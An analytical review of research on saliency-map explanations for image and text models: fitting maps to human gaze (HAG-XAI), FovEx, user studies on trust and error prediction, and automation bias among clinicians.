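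Suppose a feature map has two cells, a car cell with activation 2 and gradient 0.5, and a road cell with activation 1 and gradient −0.5. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to zero and gives a blank map. FullGrad-CAM gives the car 1 and the road −0.5, which becomes 0. With b = −1 and no blur, HAG-XAI gives the car 1 and the road 0.5, although the road counts against the detection. In both detectors that Liu and colleagues tested, training turned negative gradients positive. They take this as a sign that evidence against an object also matters in an explanation. That may be so, but readers of the finished map can no longer tell evidence against the object from evidence for it.

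### Different results for classifiers and detectors

For classification, Liu and colleagues used two CNNs, ResNet-50 and Xception, with 144 ImageNet pictures. The gaze data came from people who either named the object aloud or typed an explanation of its label. For detection, people searched 320 driving scenes for cars, trucks and buses. Forty-nine people viewed one half of the scenes and 27 the other. The detectors were YOLO-v5s, which finds and labels objects in one pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them.

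Liu and colleagues measured faithfulness with two erasure tests. The deletion test covers pixels in order of importance and the insertion test reveals them, with higher scores being better in both.

For the classifiers, fitting made the maps more plausible but usually slightly less faithful. Correlation with gaze rose in every case, to over 0.7 with gaze from the explanation task. The drop in faithfulness could be expected, because when Liu and colleagues used the human maps themselves as explanations of the classifiers, those maps scored lower on faithfulness than Grad-CAM. Fitting therefore made the Grad-CAM maps more like the less faithful human maps.

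For the detectors, the result was the opposite, and human maps did better than the existing explanation methods in most insertion tests, although the people knew nothing about how the detectors worked. HAG-XAI improved on the existing methods in plausibility and faithfulness, with one exception. The table compares HAG-XAI with maps that lack its adjustable parts and with maps that have only the fitted blur.

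| Detector and method | Correlation with gaze | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-v5s, no adjustable parts | 0.36 | 0.010 | 0.448 |
| YOLO-v5s, blur only | 0.67 | 0.081 | 0.561 |
| YOLO-v5s, full HAG-XAI | 0.69 | 0.084 | 0.566 |
| Faster R-CNN, no adjustable parts | 0.54 | 0.056 | 0.776 |
| Faster R-CNN, blur only | 0.64 | 0.132 | 0.669 |
| Faster R-CNN, full HAG-XAI | 0.72 | 0.129 | 0.670 |

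The exception is the deletion score for Faster R-CNN, which fell. Liu and colleagues discount it because the original maps for this detector are fragmented, and deleting scattered fragments can disrupt a network's output wherever the fragments are. If they are right, only the insertion test supports the claim that faithfulness rose for Faster R-CNN.

On YOLO-v5s, the blur accounted for more than 90% of the improvement on all three measures. On Faster R-CNN, the blur alone gave a slightly higher insertion score than the full method. The method therefore learned mostly how much to blur from the human data. A developer might have found an equally good blur without gaze data, for example by choosing the blur width with the best insertion score.

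### Why human maps suited the detectors

Liu and colleagues conclude that people and detectors use similar features when they look for objects, and that existing explanation methods capture those features badly. The positions of the objects could also explain the result. A detector has to locate each car, so most of its evidence probably lies on or near the car, and people searching for cars look at every car they can find. Any smooth map that covers the cars should then score well. A blurred map of the detected boxes would be a good control, because it contains no information about human attention beyond the position of the objects. A classifier, by contrast, can use the background and still give the right label.

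The gradient maps were also better than their overall scores suggest. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a shorter paper on YOLO-v5s, notes that FullGrad-CAM beat the human maps when the test deleted only a small share of the pixels. FullGrad-CAM found some specific features that the detector needed, while the human maps covered the rest of the evidence better.

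A map's similarity to human gaze is also a weak predictor of its faithfulness for a particular image. Across images, the correlation between similarity to gaze and insertion score was 0.18 for YOLO-v5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN. The correlation with deletion score was close to zero for both models.

### How far the fitted method generalises

The eight numbers differed for each detector. YOLO-v5s needed a strong blur on the gradients and almost none on the final map. Faster R-CNN needed the reverse, because one of its pooling steps leaves a grid pattern that only blurring the final map removes.

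The parameters fitted to YOLO-v5s transferred to a version of the same network trained on everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object. On 5,000 such photographs, HAG-XAI had a deletion score of 0.756, against 0.741 for Grad-CAM, and an insertion score of 0.133, against 0.109. The fitted parameters can therefore work on new images and after new training, but a new architecture needs its own parameters and some gaze data to fit them. All four networks in the study were CNNs, and the method needs their feature maps and gradients, so it can't be used on closed models.

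### FovEx

Panda, Tiezzi and colleagues (2025), in *FovEx*, imitate the eye instead of fitting a method to where people looked. Human vision is sharp in the centre and coarse around it. FovEx blurs the picture except for one soft-edged spot and gives the result to the model. It then computes how the classification loss would change if the spot moved, and moves it to lower the loss:

new position = old position − λ × (gradient of the loss with respect to the position)

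If moving one pixel to the right would lower the loss by 0.02 and λ is 100, the spot moves two pixels to the right. After a set number of moves, FovEx records the spot's position as a fixation and searches for the next one, starting again from a random position if the loss stops improving. The saliency map is the sum of soft blobs, one for each fixation.

This procedure needs gradients but doesn't depend on a particular layer, so it works unchanged on CNNs and ViTs. It is arguably more model-agnostic than HAG-XAI, and human data cannot make its maps less faithful to the model.

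Panda and colleagues tested FovEx on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. When a ViT saw only the highlighted area, its confidence fell by an average of 14.0% with FovEx, 15.7% with RISE and 40.1% with Grad-CAM. In their deletion test, where lower is better, FovEx scored 0.240, worse than all five competing methods (0.155 to 0.200). It also came last on a CNN. Panda and colleagues explain that FovEx looks for regions that are enough to keep the answer, not regions whose removal would change it. In the picture with two sufficient cues, a fixation on the duck's bill keeps the answer, so the map can miss the feet.

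Panda and colleagues also compared the ViT's maps with the gaze of people looking freely at 1,003 photographs. FovEx had a normalised scanpath saliency of 0.716, compared with 0.629 for RISE and 0.236 for Grad-CAM. Some of this lead may come from the smoothness of FovEx's maps and their emphasis on the centre of the picture, as it did in the captioning experiment. Panda and colleagues hope that FovEx will narrow the gap in interpretation between humans and machines, but a correlation with gaze cannot show that anyone understands the model better.

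### An explainer that copies people

An explanation method could reach perfect agreement by returning the human map and ignoring the model:

Φ(f, x, ŷ) = G

The model f does not appear on the right-hand side. For the duck on the pond, this explainer gives the bird 95% of the map before retraining, after retraining and with random parameters. The map is as plausible as it can be, but it contains no information about the model. For new pictures, a network that predicts human gaze, such as the human saliency imitator, could produce nearly the same maps.

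Nobody proposes a map that ignores the model as an explanation, but fitting a method to human attention maps moves towards one. HAG-XAI fits only eight numbers, too few to memorise where people look, so its maps still depend on the model's gradients and activations. A large network trained on the same objective could learn to ignore them. Liu and colleagues also suggest using HAG-XAI to generate artificial human attention maps for benchmarks. The model's influence on the maps is a limitation for that use, although showing that influence is the purpose of an explanation.

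Deletion and insertion tests may not expose an explainer that just copies human attention. Such an explainer would output the human maps used in the detection study, and those maps beat real explanation methods on insertion. A stricter test is to apply the adjusted method to two models that rely on different evidence, such as one with a planted shortcut and one without, and check whether the maps differ. Randomising the model's parameters, as Adebayo and colleagues did, can also expose a method that ignores them.

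Adjusting only the explanation could make errors harder for users to spot. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its maps look plausible for 72 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, and odd for the other 20. A user who sees an odd map should be wary, because 12 of those 20 answers are wrong. If an engineer then redraws every map to look plausible, the user knows only that 80% of answers are right. If the engineer instead redraws only the odd maps for right answers, every remaining odd map signals an error. Plausible maps help people predict errors only if they are less common when the model is wrong.

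### Recognising a picture from its map

Studies of explanations look at least at three outcomes: how much people like an explanation, measured by their ratings; how much they trust the model, measured by how often they follow it; and how well they predict when the model is right or wrong. Liking and trust can increase without people getting better at these predictions.

*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can recognise a scene from the part that a map marks as most important. The study used 60 photographs of objects, rooms and landscapes, with all but 5% of each hidden. The visible part came from people's gaze, from areas that people had drawn, or from an explanation of a CNN by Grad-CAM or XRAI, which scores whole segments of a picture. Participants saw a word such as "lighthouse", then the visible part, and pressed a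 key to say whether they matched. In the harder version, with 24 participants, the wrong words were close alternatives, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. Thirty-two people also rated from 1 to 10 how well each part showed its category, and the CNN classified the same parts.

| Source of the visible part | People's errors | People's rating | Right class in the CNN's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
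| Gaze | 7.7% | 7.9 | 13% |
| Drawing | 7.8% | 7.8 | 32% |
| Grad-CAM | 12.0% | 7.0 | 15% |
| XRAI | 14.4% | 6.3 | 17% |

People did better with the parts that other people had chosen, and their ratings followed the same order as their errors. But these results are averages, and there were large differences between kinds of picture. With Grad-CAM, the error rate was 15.0% on lighthouses and windmills, where it often marked the base of the building, and only 6.0% on offices and dining rooms, where it was as good as gaze. With XRAI, the error rate was 7.5% on lighthouses and windmills and 16.2% on offices and dining rooms.

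The CNN also did best with the drawn areas, even though Grad-CAM and XRAI were explaining that CNN. For detectors, too, human maps identified useful evidence better than the explanation methods did. Gaze was as good as drawing for people but the worst of the four for the CNN. Müller and colleagues suspect that the CNN could not make good use of the scattered blobs that gaze leaves visible. People's ratings of the maps did not reflect this difference, so they were a poor guide to how well the model could use the same areas.

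The experiment did not test people on whole pictures without maps, so it cannot show that maps are useful. In studies by Chu and colleagues (2020) and Nguyen and colleagues (2021), which Müller and colleagues review, adding maps to ordinary pictures did not help people classify them, whether the maps marked relevant or irrelevant areas. People recognise most photographs at a glance, so a map gives them little extra help.

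### Predicting when the model will be wrong

Akula and Zhu (2022) measured prediction directly in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, where "attention" means saliency maps. They divided 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool into nine groups. Every group first saw pictures of birds with a CNN's predictions. Five groups also saw saliency maps, made with class activation mapping, Grad-CAM, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation or SmoothGrad. Three groups saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw none.

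Participants then judged which pictures the CNN would classify correctly. Akula and Zhu define justified positive trust as the share of the CNN's correct answers that a person expected to be correct, and justified negative trust as the share of its errors that the person expected to be errors. Someone who trusts the CNN blindly scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Their measure of reliance combines the two, so it reflects whether people know when to trust the model, which can't be measured by asking them "Do you trust this system?"

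None of the five groups with maps differed significantly from the group without explanations. Two other kinds of explanation did better than the maps. One showed how much a named concept, such as stripes, mattered to the prediction, and the other showed what change to the picture would have led to a different prediction. The maps also didn't help people judge which of three CNNs was most reliable.

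Participants also found the maps less useful, rating them between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations. But ratings of confidence and understandability did not differ significantly between the groups, so satisfaction with an explanation has several parts.

This is evidence against a large benefit from maps, but with about 20 people per group, the study could easily miss a modest one. Akula and Zhu do not give the trust scores that would show its possible size. They also assume that the maps were faithful.

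Maps may be better suited to other questions. Müller and colleagues report that Colin and colleagues (2022) found maps helped users detect a model's biases and work out its strategy, but not understand its failures. This fits the limits of a location map, which can show that a model relied on the background but not that it drew a wrong conclusion from the right part of the picture.

### How readers misjudge word highlights

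Even a perfectly faithful map helps only if people read it correctly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews, with each word shaded in red, supposedly according to its importance to a model that judged sentiment. For one word per sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model. The shading was in fact random, so any consistent tendency to rate long or emotional words as more important had to come from the readers.

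Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But readers also rated longer words higher, up to about eight letters, perhaps because their coloured boxes are larger. They rated words in longer sentences lower. They also rated strongly positive or negative words higher than the colour justified, which suggests that they were partly judging which words they would have used themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, unsure why punctuation would matter.

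A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length and sentence length. A third, with 60 people and real scores from Integrated Gradients, confirmed the effect of word length but not those of sentence length or sentiment. The effect of sentiment, which is the most relevant to plausibility, is therefore supported only by one study and the participants' comments.

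If readers already discount the surprising parts of a map, such as a highlighted full stop, fitting maps to human expectations becomes riskier. These parts are the most likely to reveal a shortcut, and removing them would confirm what readers already believed.

Schuff and colleagues also tried changing only the display. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length, and correcting the colours reduced the drift in people's ratings during the experiment. Both changes adapt the explanation to its readers without moving the scores towards what readers expect.

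### Doctors and wrong advice

In medicine, saliency maps are popular, but their effect on decisions is small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. In a more rigorous study of 35 neurosurgeons, diagnostic accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map, so the map added only 0.8 percentage points. Of the decisions that doctors changed because of the explanation, 31% were wrong.

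Wrong advice is a harder test of explanations. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who preferred a box around the finding together with a written report. Across all the types of explanation tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. This does not show that the explanations caused the trust, because doctors also follow wrong advice without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

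Marks on the image can have a similar effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of cases called unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. These marks were the detector's findings, not saliency maps, but a heatmap also directs a doctor to a spot and suggests that something is there.

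Explanations in words show more clearly that trust and prediction can change independently. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding them raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People made slightly better decisions overall, but there was no sign that they got better at telling good advice from bad. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites earlier work in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the model was wrong, they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

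### When plausible maps are worth having

Plausibility still has value. A noisy map can hide real evidence, and smoothing the map can make it visible, as the insertion scores for the detectors suggest. Müller and colleagues, citing a study by Nourani and colleagues (2019), also report that maps that make no sense to people can lead them to distrust an accurate model. If a model is reliable and its maps are merely noisy, making them easier to read could keep users from rejecting good advice.

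The form of an explanation can affect accuracy too. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises an experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024) on AI-assisted radiology. Doctors who saw explanations based on features of the image in front of them were more accurate, and more open to the AI's advice, than those who saw ones based on typical examples. The doctors were largely unaware of this influence, so asking them which explanation they found more helpful might not have revealed it.

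A map can also be useful for showing people where to look. If it directs a radiologist to a small fracture that they can then see for themselves, it has helped, whether or not the model used that spot. Used this way, the map is a second prediction, of where the fracture is. Developers can fit it to human marks without misleading anyone, as long as they label it as a location and not as the model's reason. They should then measure how often the location is right.

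The difficulty arises when users also need the same map to check the model. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, uses saliency maps so that users can see whether the AI's output relates to the appropriate area of the image or to one they consider inconsequential. A map fitted to expert gaze would tend to show the appropriate area even when the output relates to another.

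A study of whether a map helps in this role has to include cases where the model is wrong. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Comparing these counts across three groups, shown no map, the original map or the adjusted map, would separate the effect of the adjustment from the effect of showing any map.
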